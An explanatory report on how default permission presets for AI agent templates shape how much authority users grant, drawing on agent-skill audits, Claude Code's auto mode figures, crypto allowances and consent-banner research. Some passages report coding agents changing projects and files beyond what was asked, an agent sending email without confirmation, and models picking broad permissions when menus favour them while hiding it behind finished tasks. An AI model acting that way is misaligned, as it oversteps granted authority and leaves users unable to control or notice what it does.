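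SkillScope confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. On 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, it had an F1 score of 94.53%, which combines the share of over-privileged skills it found with the share of its flags that were correct. Half of those 200 were over-privileged, a much larger share than in the marketplaces, so false alarms could make up more of the 6,590 than of the skills it flagged in the test. But SkillScope checks only the actions that a skill leads an agent to take, so a skill that never deletes anything passes even if the agent running it has permission to delete. The share of skills that run with more permissions than they need is therefore probably higher than 10%.

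SkillScope also rewrites skills so that an over-privileged action runs only when the request calls for it. In testing, this cut over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task.

A template author can run the same test manually by switching off access to contacts and checking whether the agent tidies a set of test inboxes equally well. The set has to be varied, because a permission that matters in one inbox out of fifty can look unnecessary in the first ten. The harm from removing too many permissions is easy to overlook. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that evaluations of least-privilege systems should count wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the simulated user's confirmation,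 depending on how cautious that user was.

### Needed, intended and wanted

A permission can be necessary for a task and still allow more than the person meant. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give coding agents and then surveyed 115 others. Two interviewees described agents making changes that they hadn't asked for but that the agents' permissions allowed. One had given an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed other projects too. The other found that an agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited the project's README, its introductory document.

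In the inbox example, "file what you have dealt with" has the same gap. The agent needs permission to archive, but the person probably didn't mean for it to archive an unanswered letter from the tax office. Removing the permission would break the template, so its author could instead restrict archiving to threads in which the person sent the last message.

People may want to grant even less than a task needs. In the same survey, 58.9% of those who answered the permission questions said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. Even the four-permission version of "Tidy my inbox" grants more than they would allow, although the task can't be done with less. The respondents were software practitioners who mostly had coding in mind, so the share is presumably much lower among people looking for an inbox assistant.

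Asking people which permissions a task needs is an unreliable alternative to the audit. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 people trained an imaginary assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't require. Of the participants, 97.0% shared unnecessary data at least once, 91.1% withheld required data at least once, and none got every decision right.

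Participants shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and nearly 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. People who read a template's defaults as advice could easily make the same mistake and think its excess permissions are necessary. Participants also sometimes withheld data deliberately. They refused to share a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport details 54.0% of the time, and those who held back such data often reported strong privacy concerns. The researchers had decided which data each task required, and they note that a dummy value could sometimes have replaced the child's name.

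Preferences also differ too much for one template to suit everyone. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults on how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI system to do. For communication tasks, 25.3% of answers were "the entire amount", the highest share in any of the nine areas. For mental health and emotional support, 31.8% were "none". Personal finance split people most evenly, with 17.0% choosing "the entire amount" and 18.7% "none".

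Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI system does much of the work while a human stays involved or has the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to keep review, approval or control, so the support for human involvement is weaker than the conclusion suggests. People may think of asking for control only after something has gone wrong, or they may take it for granted.

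An experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) fits the idea that people take a confirmation step for granted. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5. For one task, they had the agent draft and send an email to a professor. It sent the email without showing it to them first, and all 20 students named the missing confirmation as a risk. Their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. One student admitted telling the agent to send the message but still thought it should have stopped for review. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, in which the agent does the job competently but the person regrets that it acted without asking.

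People had the least desire to approve the agent's actions in the high-stakes task, which was checking which version of an assignment to submit. The agent only gave advice, which the student could check before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people react to actions that can't be undone and that others can see, though they acknowledge that the two tasks differed in other ways. If they are right, an audit should give those two properties the most weight, even when the task needs the permission. For example, a template for sending replies needs permission to send, so an audit that only compared permissions with the task would pass it. The template's author should still have the agent show each message before sending it.

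## Choosing the starting level of authority

An agent that shows each message before sending it interrupts the person using it. People will put up with a few interruptions a day, but if a template makes the agent ask about everything, they may turn the questions off, and the agent will then send and delete without anyone checking. Whoever sets the default therefore needs to know how much authority people will give the agent after using it for a while.

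A narrow default either withholds a permission altogether or grants it but requires the user's approval before each use. Claude Code, the source of most of the evidence, took the second approach until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that old default, now named Manual mode, "purposefully conservative".

### The case for a narrow default

If most people keep the default setting, a narrow default protects those who never open the settings page. In the earlier inbox estimate, even the weakest default effect gave 600 of 10,000 people an agent that could send mail solely because the vendor had preselected that permission.

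People also make better decisions about authority after they have seen the agent's work. Someone who adds "Tidy my inbox" on Monday can't know whether its replies are any good. By Thursday they have read thirty of its drafts and can use them to decide whether to let it send replies.

Mistakes in a narrow default are also easier to find, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 in the same paper that set out least privilege. If a system refuses everything that isn't expressly allowed, a mistake usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains. A mistake in a system that allows everything except what is banned lets something through, possibly for years before anyone notices.

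The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with its capability. So a more capable model does not by itself justify starting the inbox template with more permissions.

### The case for a wider default

A narrow default protects people only while they leave it on and read the prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Most of its users were developers who could judge a shell command, but they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that if a person's approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest.

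People who tire of permission prompts also tend to grant the broadest authority, because that takes the least work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two ways to avoid prompts before 2026. A sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections, was safe, but the user had to configure it for each new capability. A flag that turned off every prompt needed no upkeep but gave no protection. Writing standing rules by hand was also tedious, and one blanket rule would have ended that work. In Vorwerck (2026), *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic post about three business customers, an engineering manager at Garner Health describes curating lists of approved commands and then watching Claude Code reject commands that chained several together.

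A default that lets routine actions through and stops the few dangerous ones could therefore leave agents with less authority overall than a stricter default that people abandon. Agents also get more work done under it. In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most prompts, and Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

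The crux is how many people abandon the narrow default, and how far they go when they do.

### What people did when Claude Code asked about every action

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for June 2026, when asking was still the default:

- 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own standing rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.
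- 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode, which skips the prompts, or had answered "don't ask again" to a shell command.
- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Many of the rules were very broad. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so an agent that can use Python freely can write and run a script that deletes or uploads files. If both percentages refer to all users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule allowed the agent to do almost anything.

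The other two figures are harder to interpret. The 62% includes people who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless test command. The 25% counts sessions, so heavy users count many times. If a tenth of users run 30 sessions a month, all in bypass mode, and everyone else runs 10 with prompts, bypass mode accounts for 25% of sessions but only 10% of users. Bypass mode may also have been a sensible choice in some of the sessions counted. Anthropic publishes a ready-made container for running Claude Code unattended inside a boundary, where skipping the prompts does much less harm.

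An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. This fits with the idea that people gradually move away from a narrow default as they use a product daily, though Anthropic notes that part of the rise may be people setting up the product the way they like it.

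Part of the rise in auto-approval may also come from a change in who is counted. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted auto-approval from the start. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people from their first session to their 750th.

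Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the increase as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight.

That is plausible, but the interruptions may not do what the prompts were meant to do. A turn without prompts can contain many more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns could mean fewer interruptions per action than before. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or a correction (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Of these, only interrupting an agent because it was doing too much sounds like stopping overreach.

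Supervising an agent and stepping in when needed also works better for programming than for email. Anthropic points out that developers can test and review software before releasing it. Interrupting an agent after it has sent an email achieves very little.

### The change of default in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. It justified the change partly with a test in which the automated reviewer stopped dangerous commands far more often than 1,053 paid testers did. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that day that the new default applied unless a user or administrator had pinned another setting.

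| Who | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| People who had never set a mode | Moved to auto mode, with a notice |
| People who had saved a different mode | Kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching |
| Teams whose administrator had set a mode | No change |
| Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider | Kept the old default for the time being, with auto mode optional |

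The last group has since moved as well. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is now the built-in default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start in Manual mode, as do unattended runs. In unattended runs, the program refuses any action that needs approval unless someone approved it in advance.

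If a person's standing rules were already broad, the new default narrowed what the agent could do unchecked. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow arbitrary code, such as those for Python, so that those commands go to the reviewer. The rules apply again as soon as the person leaves auto mode.

In March, before the switch, Anthropic had described auto mode as a big improvement for anyone who was skipping all prompts but "arguably a regression" for anyone who was checking every action carefully. Careful users who were content with the old default had no reason to save it as a personal setting, so the switch moved them to auto mode along with everyone else. If they notice the change, they can go back with one keystroke for a single session or permanently with a line in a settings file. A vendor planning a similar switch could first ask users who have been rejecting actions when prompted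 whether they want to keep the prompts.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before it reached their organisations. These apps also serve people who don't program, whereas the published data came from Claude Code. Permission prompts are arguably even less useful to someone who can't read a shell command. Anthropic made that point about Cowork, its agent for general office work, but there it proposed a fixed boundary that is always on, which gives more protection than an automated reviewer provides.

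Anthropic has not said how many people switched back, and nobody else appears to have published a count. Because the dates were staggered, for several weeks some customers had the new default while others kept the old one. Anthropic could therefore check whether bypass sessions became rarer only in the first group. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence for the wider default than the June figures, which show that people left a narrow default but not whether they would have stayed with a wider one.

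The only published accounts come from satisfied customers, and several of them had limited the agent's authority again for some tasks. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses auto mode for all his coding but checks each code review himself before it goes to colleagues. The manager at Garner Health blocks automatic approval of Slack messages and emails. An engineer at the software company Gusto verifies each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. They kept the prompts for actions that reach other people or could do lasting damage, which the earlier audit of the inbox template also ranked as most serious.

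### When a narrow default leaves agents with more authority

The inbox template can illustrate the argument with some invented figures. Suppose version A starts with the four permissions the task needs, and 25% of people get so tired of its requests that they switch on all twelve. Version B starts with five permissions and interrupts less, so only 5% switch on all twelve.

If *d* is the number of permissions in the default and *e* is the share of people who escape to all twelve, then:

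average permissions per person = *d* + *e* × (12 − *d*)

Version A averages 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 6.0 permissions, and version B averages 5 + 0.05 × 7 = 5.35. The default with more permissions therefore leaves agents with less authority on average. If *e* is the share of people who escape from version A, the two averages are equal when 4 + 8*e* = 5.35, which gives *e* = 0.169. Version A leaves agents with less authority only if fewer than about 17% of people escape from it.

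| Default | Share who escape | Average permissions | People with all twelve, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 permissions | 25% | 6.0 | 250 |
| 4 permissions | 17% | 5.36 | 170 |
| 4 permissions | 10% | 4.8 | 100 |
| 5 permissions | 5% | 5.35 | 50 |
| 6 permissions | 5% | 6.3 | 50 |

In the last row, adding a sixth permission that doesn't reduce escapes any further makes the wider default worse than version A, even with 25% of people escaping. The Claude Code data can't settle which row a real template would fall in, because 25% of sessions could come from 25% of people or, as in the earlier illustration, from 10%. Without the sixth permission, the wider default is better if 25% of people escape, but the narrow one is better if only 10% do.

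An average also doesn't show how many people have an agent that can do everything. At an escape rate of 10%, version A has the lower average but twice as many of these people. A designer who worries mainly about an attacker forwarding the whole mailbox should compare their numbers, and version A has fewer of them only if the escape rate is below 5%.

The choice of the fifth permission matters a great deal. If it is reading contacts, version B exposes everyone to a small loss of privacy. If it is sending messages, all 1,000 people have an agent that can write in their name, compared with 250 under version A. Unfortunately, granting the fifth permission reduces the escapes only if people keep getting asked about it, and in an inbox they are more likely to be asked about sending messages than reading contacts.

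A designer can also limit how many permissions people gain by escaping. If the widest preset on the menu had eight permissions, version A would average 4 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.0 even with a quarter of people escaping, which is fewer than version B. Bans can limit individual permissions in the same way. A ban on creating forwarding rules would protect even the most impatient users if it held in every mode, as Claude Code's bans do.

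### Unlimited allowances in cryptocurrency wallets

Even a single permission can grant a great deal of authority if it has no limit on amount or time. One measured example is cryptocurrency software that asked for such permissions by default.

Many digital assets on the Ethereum network follow a standard called ERC20. Before an app such as an exchange can trade someone's tokens, the owner must record an allowance, which states how many tokens the app may move. The allowance and the trade are separate transactions, each with a fee, so apps saved their users money by asking once for an unlimited allowance. A person who wanted to trade 100 tokens would give the app the right to move every token of that kind they owned, including any they bought later, until they cancelled the allowance.

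In *Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (2022), Wang, Zhou and colleagues examined all 25.4 million allowance transactions up to the end of July 2021 and found that 60% were unlimited. Among users of three widely used tokens, they classed 22% as at high risk of theft. They also inspected the screens of 22 apps and nine wallets. All 22 apps requested unlimited allowances, only three of the 31 interfaces explained how allowances work, and only five let the user change the amount.

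People could lose much more than the amount of the transaction that had prompted the allowance. In 2020 an app called UniCat, which promised high returns on deposits, used its unlimited allowances to take tokens that people had never deposited, about $140,000 in all. Faulty code in legitimate apps led to larger losses. Attackers used the allowances of Furucombo's users to steal more than $15 million in February 2021, and Multichain lost about $44.5 million in a similar way in January 2022.

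In the largest theft that Wang and colleagues list, attackers took $120 million from users of Badger in December 2021. They altered the app's website so that visitors granted new allowances directly to the attackers. The users approved these requests on a familiar screen, rather than forgetting an old permission, and requests for large allowances were by then routine.

These figures don't measure a default effect. Users couldn't change the amount in 26 of the 31 interfaces, so the unlimited allowance was closer to a condition of use than a default. Some people would have chosen it anyway to save on fees. The data are also five years old, and wallets may have improved since.

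An agent template asks for "always allow" to spare the user a prompt, much as an app asks for an unlimited allowance to spare the user a fee. Both save the user a little each time but leave them exposed long after the task is done.

### Limits on money, time and use

Wang and colleagues define good practice as approving only the amount a transaction needs and spending it promptly. Of the nearly 1.5 million behaviour patterns they detected, 0.2% met that standard. Advising users to limit an agent's authority would probably work no better, so template authors have to build the limits into the defaults.

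A spending cap is the most direct limit, and it works best when a program outside the model enforces it. *APort Vault* (2026) tested payment agents under attack with a separate layer that checked each payment against a policy. None of 69,297 cases ended in a transfer that the policy didn't permit, but this result is less conclusive because nearly half the outcomes at the middle levels of difficulty came from a single session of attacks. The layer refused only 187 of the 25,640 calls it evaluated, less than 1%. A cap also has to cover total spending, because a limit of £50 per payment still lets an agent spend £2,000 over forty payments. Even a payment within every limit can go to the wrong person.

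Time limits keep an agent from holding access after it no longer needs it. Anthropic gives each Cowork session its own token, which has less authority than the user's login and which Anthropic can cancel separately. Someone who steals the token gets only that session's access. For a one-off job like clearing a backlog of mail, the template could end all access when the job finishes. A template that tidies the inbox every morning needs lasting access to new mail, but not to the archive.

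Widening an agent's authority for one task suits people who only occasionally need it to do more. Claude Code users can use a command-line option to choose a wider mode for a single session without changing their saved default. But a permanent change is just as easy to make and saves effort the next time. The inbox template could list the temporary option first in its prompt, for example "Send these six replies", and put "Always allow sending" in the settings.

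Some designers give the agent more authority as the user approves more of its requests. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that stops asking about low-risk plans once a user has approved nearly all requests (95% in its test). Even then, it still asks when a plan touches security-sensitive files. That exception is essential because a high approval rate can mean either that the user trusts the agent or that they have stopped reading, and without it the system would remove checks fastest for the users who review plans least.

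Permissions can also expire when nobody uses them. Since 2020, Android phones have withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that go unopened for a few months. In the invented example, suppose the 25% who switched on all twelve permissions use only five. If the other seven lapse after a month, the average under version A falls from 6.0 to 4.25 without prompting anyone. Mistaken expiry does little harm because the person can grant the permission again, although a rarely used permission may lapse just before the yearly task that needs it.

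When a permission expires, the changes an agent made under it remain. For example, a forwarding rule created in the first week keeps working after the permission to create such rules has lapsed. The template therefore has to list the forwarding rules, shared folders and scheduled jobs the agent has set up and offer to remove them when the permission ends.

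## Building and testing the menu of presets

A person who finds a default too narrow or too wide can usually pick another preset from a menu. Suppose a "Tidy my inbox" template offers "Read only", "Standard" and "Full access". Whoever builds the menu decides what each preset contains, which one is in the middle, whether one is labeled "recommended" and how easily people can refuse all three. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from studies of taxi tips, donations, phone permissions and cookie banners.

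### How a menu can narrow or widen delegation

A menu narrows delegation when it steers people towards handing over a bounded job instead of a whole account. It widens delegation when it suggests a job they would never have thought to hand over, or bundles permissions they didn't want with ones they did. UiPath's Delegate has shortcuts that narrow delegation and others that widen it. One click on "Banking" blocks the agent from 54 sites, which few people would type in one by one. Another click can mark a whole category of apps, such as terminals or file managers, as trusted, and the agent may then use any of them without asking.

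A designer has to count both jobs and permissions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people have a cluttered inbox. Given a blank text box, 300 of them write a request and grant all twelve permissions. Given a menu, 700 hand the job over, because the menu gave them the idea.

| What people see | People who hand over the inbox | Excess permissions each | Total excess permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
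| Blank box | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Menu with a five-permission preset | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| Menu with a twelve-permission preset | 700 | 8 | 5,600 |

The five-permission menu cuts the total excess by more than two thirds. But it also lets agents read 400 more mailboxes, and a malicious email can now reach 700 agents instead of 300. A vendor that tracked only the permissions per user would miss this extra exposure.

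### The range of options and the pull of the middle

The card screens in New York taxis suggest three tips and let passengers type in another amount. *Default Tips* (Haggag and Paci, 2014) studied over 13 million rides. One company's screens suggested $2, $3 and $4 for fares under $15, and 20%, 25% and 30% for fares above that. The suggestions therefore jumped to $3, $3.75 and $4.50 at $15, although a $14.90 ride is much the same as a $15.10 one. The higher suggestions led to much larger tips, but more passengers left no tip on the card.

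Hoover (2020), in *Asking for Too Much?*, questioned the finding about refusals. Part of the original analysis compared two companies' screens, which differed in layout as well as in the amounts suggested. Hoover instead studied a change at one company, Creative Mobile Technologies, which raised its suggested tips by five percentage points in February 2011 and kept the layout. He compared its cabs with those of its competitor, whose suggestions stayed the same. On fares of at least $15, tips rose by about $0.57, and the increase lasted through the rest of the year. The share of passengers who left no tip did not change significantly.

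The passengers who used one of the three buttons chose as follows:

| Button | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15% tip: chosen by 46% | 20% tip: chosen by 77% |
| Middle | 20% tip: chosen by 47% | 25% tip: chosen by 19% |
| High | 25% tip: chosen by 8% | 30% tip: chosen by 3% |

In 1989 the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson described the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it stands between two others. The taxi data only partly support this. The 25% tip roughly doubled its share when it moved to the middle, though the higher suggestions may also have changed what passengers considered a normal tip. But most passengers stuck with 20%, which Hoover takes to be the customary tip, even though it had become the lowest suggestion. If they had mostly been choosing the middle button, its share would have stayed at 47%.

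There is no customary amount of authority to give an inbox agent, so an option's position might matter more on an agent's menu than it did for taxi tips. According to a University of Michigan School of Information summary of Hoover's later published work, suggested tips have more influence on people in unfamiliar settings, and anyone adding their first agent is in one. A vendor could then make a six-permission "Standard" preset look moderate by listing a twelve-permission preset after it. Most people in Yan's experiment chose "ask" from "allow, ask, never", but this doesn't show that position influenced them, because "ask" is a cautious answer as well as the middle one.

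The taxi results also suggest that if a vendor drops "Read only" and makes "Standard" the narrowest preset, many people will probably take "Standard", as passengers took the new lowest tip, and others will try to avoid the presets. The share of passengers who used any of the buttons fell by 13 percentage points after the change. Passengers who disliked all three could type in a number, but if an agent's menu has no "Customise" button, people can avoid the presets only by giving up on the template.

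Unlike a tip, scope is not a single number. Wheeler and colleagues found that people made separate judgments about how much work an AI should do, how closely they should stay involved, how much it should lead and who should make the consequential decisions. Someone may be happy for an agent to delete newsletters without asking but not want it to open anything from their doctor. No setting on a scale from "Read only" to "Full access" matches that preference. If the names described the work, such as "Sort", "Sort and draft" and "Sort, draft and send", people could at least see what each step up the menu adds.

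### Preselecting a low or a high preset

Across eight studies with 11,508 participants, Goswami and Urminsky (2016), in *When Should the Ask be a Nudge?*, found that a low default donation amount increased the share of people who gave but reduced the average gift. According to a Macmillan teaching text, participants in one study entered a prize draw and said how much of any winnings they would donate. They chose from $0, $0.50, $2, $5, $10 and $15, with one amount preselected.

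A charity that preselects a small donation has to weigh gaining more donors against receiving less from each. A template author who wants many users and little excess scope would welcome both effects, since preselecting "Read only" might persuade more people to try the template while each of them grants less access. But a read-only agent can't tidy anything, and the benefit is lost if users soon switch to "Full access" for that reason.

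Goswami and Urminsky also found that introducing any default, low or high, weakened the effect of other cues, such as favourable information about the charity. If the same holds for agents, a warning beside "Full access" will have less effect on a menu with a preselected option than on one without. A vendor that relies on warnings should test them on the menu it intends to ship.

Donors know what a gift will cost them, which may be why they hesitate over large ones. People give up nothing at the moment they grant an agent an extra permission, so fewer of them may look for a reason to grant less. A low default might therefore limit an agent's permissions less than it limits donations.

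### "Recommended" labels and ready-made profiles

If people already read a default as advice, a "recommended" label makes the advice explicit. But the vendor usually recommends the same preset to everyone. A privacy profile is more personal because its recommended settings come from people with similar preferences.

To build such profiles, Liu, Andersen and colleagues gave 84 Android users an app for managing permissions (*To Deny, or Not to Deny*, 2016). In the second week, the app sent them a daily message about how often their other apps had used a permission and, where known, why. The messages were meant to make people think about settings they might otherwise have ignored. The researchers then grouped people with similar final settings, taking into account the type of app, the permission and the purpose. New users answered a few questions that matched them to a profile, and a "privacy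 assistant" recommended settings from it.

In the final version of the study, *Follow My Recommendations*, 72 people tried the assistant on their own phones and adopted 78.7% of its recommendations. When daily messages then invited them to reconsider, they changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted. Inertia alone probably doesn't explain this, because participants in the earlier draft, which covered 51 people, did change other permissions that the assistant had made no recommendation about. In that draft, people with the assistant also ended up with more restrictive settings than a control group and felt more comfortable with them.

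The recommendations followed from each person's own answers, so many people would presumably have picked the same settings unaided, and the 78.7% does not measure the effect of a label. To measure that effect, researchers would have to show the same preset with and without the label. The participants were also unusual: 78 of the 84 people behind the profiles were men, their median age was 23, and all had phones modified to remove the manufacturer's restrictions.

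For the inbox template, the equivalent would be two or three questions before the menu, such as "Do you want to check every reply yourself?", with the label on the preset that fits the answers. Software might also predict the settings those questions don't cover. Wu and colleagues' model predicted people's decisions about sharing data with an agent's tools with 66.9% accuracy when it had no earlier choices to go on, and one to four earlier choices improved accuracy by 10.8%. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate. A template could use the confident predictions for labels and leave the other settings off until the person decides.

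Even 94.4% may be too low for some permissions. The phone settings in Liu and colleagues' study mostly controlled access to data, such as location or contacts. A person can switch that access off after a wrong guess, but can't take back an email the agent has sent. The assistant's designers also had no stake in what people allowed, whereas a vendor may earn more from an agent that does more.

### Where to put "Not now" and "Customise"

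Cookie banners provide the clearest evidence on refusal buttons. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues had 40 people install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Participants saw each of eight designs four times.

Moving "reject all" off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. People could still refuse by opening another page, but 93.1% of interactions stayed on the first. A "Customise" link that leads to a second screen is therefore a weak safeguard on an agent's menu, and "Not now" should appear beside the presets at the same size.

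Showing individual choices on the first page, by type of data use or by company, lowered acceptance by 8 to 20 percentage points. But only 17 of 1,280 answers accepted some uses or companies and not others. More often, people pressed "submit" with everything still switched off, so the detailed controls may have worked mainly as another way to refuse. If so, listing the twelve permissions under the presets will reduce grants only if the boxes start unticked.

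Preselecting options can raise acceptance enormously. Nouwens and colleagues cite a study by Utz and colleagues in which it rose from 0.16% to 83.55%. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) reports over 80,000 users in what appear to be the same experiments. A gap that wide suggests that nearly everyone who answered pressed the confirm button whether or not the boxes were ticked.

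The 40 participants were mostly young and university-educated, and many came from a computer science mailing list. The plausible range for the effect of the missing button is wide, roughly 15 to 29 points. Answering a cookie banner also differs from setting up an agent. The banner blocks a page people want to see, and they usually lose nothing by refusing cookies. Someone adding "Tidy my inbox" wants the agent and would have to go without it after pressing "Not now", so fewer people would press that than pressed "reject all", which accounted for 34.1% of answers. For most people, the practical way to grant less authority is to choose a narrow preset that can still do the job.

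### No published test with people

No published experiment appears to have randomised the menu of presets people see when setting up an agent and then measured the scope of the authority they granted. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) compared three levels of autonomy, from an agent that needed approval for every message to one that sent everything itself, but the researchers assigned the levels instead of letting participants choose. Yan compared ways of controlling an agent (approving each action, leaving decisions to an automated reviewer and setting standing rules) but did not compare different menus of presets.

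In the closest experiment, AI models made the choices. *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested screen-operating agents on tasks involving photos, files, mail and other everyday software. Before finishing a task, the agent reached a permission menu with a minimum option that was enough for the job, a broad option and an option to refuse. The researchers varied only how the menu presented these options. The table shows how often three models chose the minimum on tasks that needed one permission.

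| Model | Neutral menu | Broad option emphasised | Broad option preselected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 82% | 40% | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72% | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT6-Luna | 88% | 64% | 46% | 40% |

Each percentage is based on only 50 versions of the menu, so the difference between 46% and 40% is just three menus. The drops from the neutral menu are too large to dismiss as a difference of a few menus. With both cues, the agents still finished 98% to 100% of their tasks, so a person who looked only at the finished work could not tell that the agent had granted too much. Preselecting the minimum raised correct choices to between 96% and 100%, but with the minimum preselected, the oldest model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, finished only 64% of its tasks.

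These results can't replace tests on people, because a model that reads screenshots may respond to a highlighted button for different reasons than a person would. They apply directly when someone tells one agent to install a template for another, since a model then chooses from the menu. When Wang and colleagues prompted GPT6-Luna to work out the minimum permission and check its choice against the task, it chose correctly 98% to 100% of the time on the menus that favoured the broad option. A vendor could try a similar step with people by asking them, before showing the presets, what the agent needs to do.

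### An experiment on agent menus

An experiment could give every participant the same practice mailbox, agent and goal of clearing the inbox. It could start from Yan's materials, which simulate a day of 18 actions in about 15 minutes. In that simulation, an assistant sorts the participant's inbox and calendar, gets them to the airport and completes their travel plans. The experiment would randomly assign each participant to one of three set-up screens.

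The first group would type a request in their own words and then tick permissions on a list of all twelve, with nothing ticked in advance. The second and third groups would choose from these menus:

| Preset | Narrow menu | Wide menu |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Read messages | Read messages, contacts and the calendar |
| Standard | The four permissions the task needs | Those four, plus sending messages and reading contacts |
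| Widest | The four, plus sending messages | All twelve |

The last preset is called "Widest" because its five permissions are not full access. Both menus list what each preset contains, and neither has a label or a preselected option. They also offer "Customise", which opens the first group's list, and "Not now". If people choose by position, the wide menu will give agents far more authority than the other. If they read the contents, they will choose a narrower preset or open the list, and the menus will differ less in how much authority agents receive. Taxi passengers showed some of both patterns.

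The experiment needs four outcomes:

- **Excess scope.** Two raters who don't know which screen a person saw decide which permissions the request needed, and the researchers count the rest. The main measure is whether the agent ends up able to send messages, create forwarding rules or open links, the three excess permissions that are both hard to undo and able to reach outsiders.
- **Permissions never used.** The agent's log shows which permissions it used. This can differ from excess scope, since an agent may use a permission just because it has it.
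- **Approval of an out-of-task request.** Near the end, the agent asks to pay a small invoice it has found in the mail. None of the twelve permissions covers payments, so everyone whose agent is running sees the prompt.
- **Later revocation.** A week later, each person gets a list of the permissions the agent still holds, with a switch beside each.

People who choose "Read only" need to be counted separately. They grant little authority, but the agent can't do the job, so counting them as successes would raise the score of a menu that stops people getting what they asked for. Wang and colleagues therefore also measure the share of attempts in which the agent finished the task with the minimum permission.

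The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose 50% of people on one screen, and 60% on another, end up with at least one of the three dangerous permissions. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² = 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Three groups require 1,155 people in total. Comparing every pair of groups takes three tests, each of which could produce a false result by chance, and the usual correction for that raises the figure to about 513 per group. Halving the difference, to 50% against 55%, roughly quadruples the original per-group figure, to about 1,560.

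Revocation is harder to measure. If 5% of people on one screen and 10% on another withdraw a permission, the same calculation gives a sample size of about 430 people per group, or about 620 if three in ten don't return after the week. A group that grants more also has more to revoke, so a high revocation rate doesn't by itself show that a screen worked. It is fairer to compare the share of all people assigned to each screen whose agents still have excess scope at the end of the week.

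People may also revoke few permissions in real products because they can't find the switch, or because there isn't one. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. In mid-2026 they also tried five commercial agents. In Claude Cowork they found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder for good. New sessions started without access, but an old session still had it when reopened. Wu and colleagues found that people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes, so the practice agent should make the same mistakes, or none, in every group.

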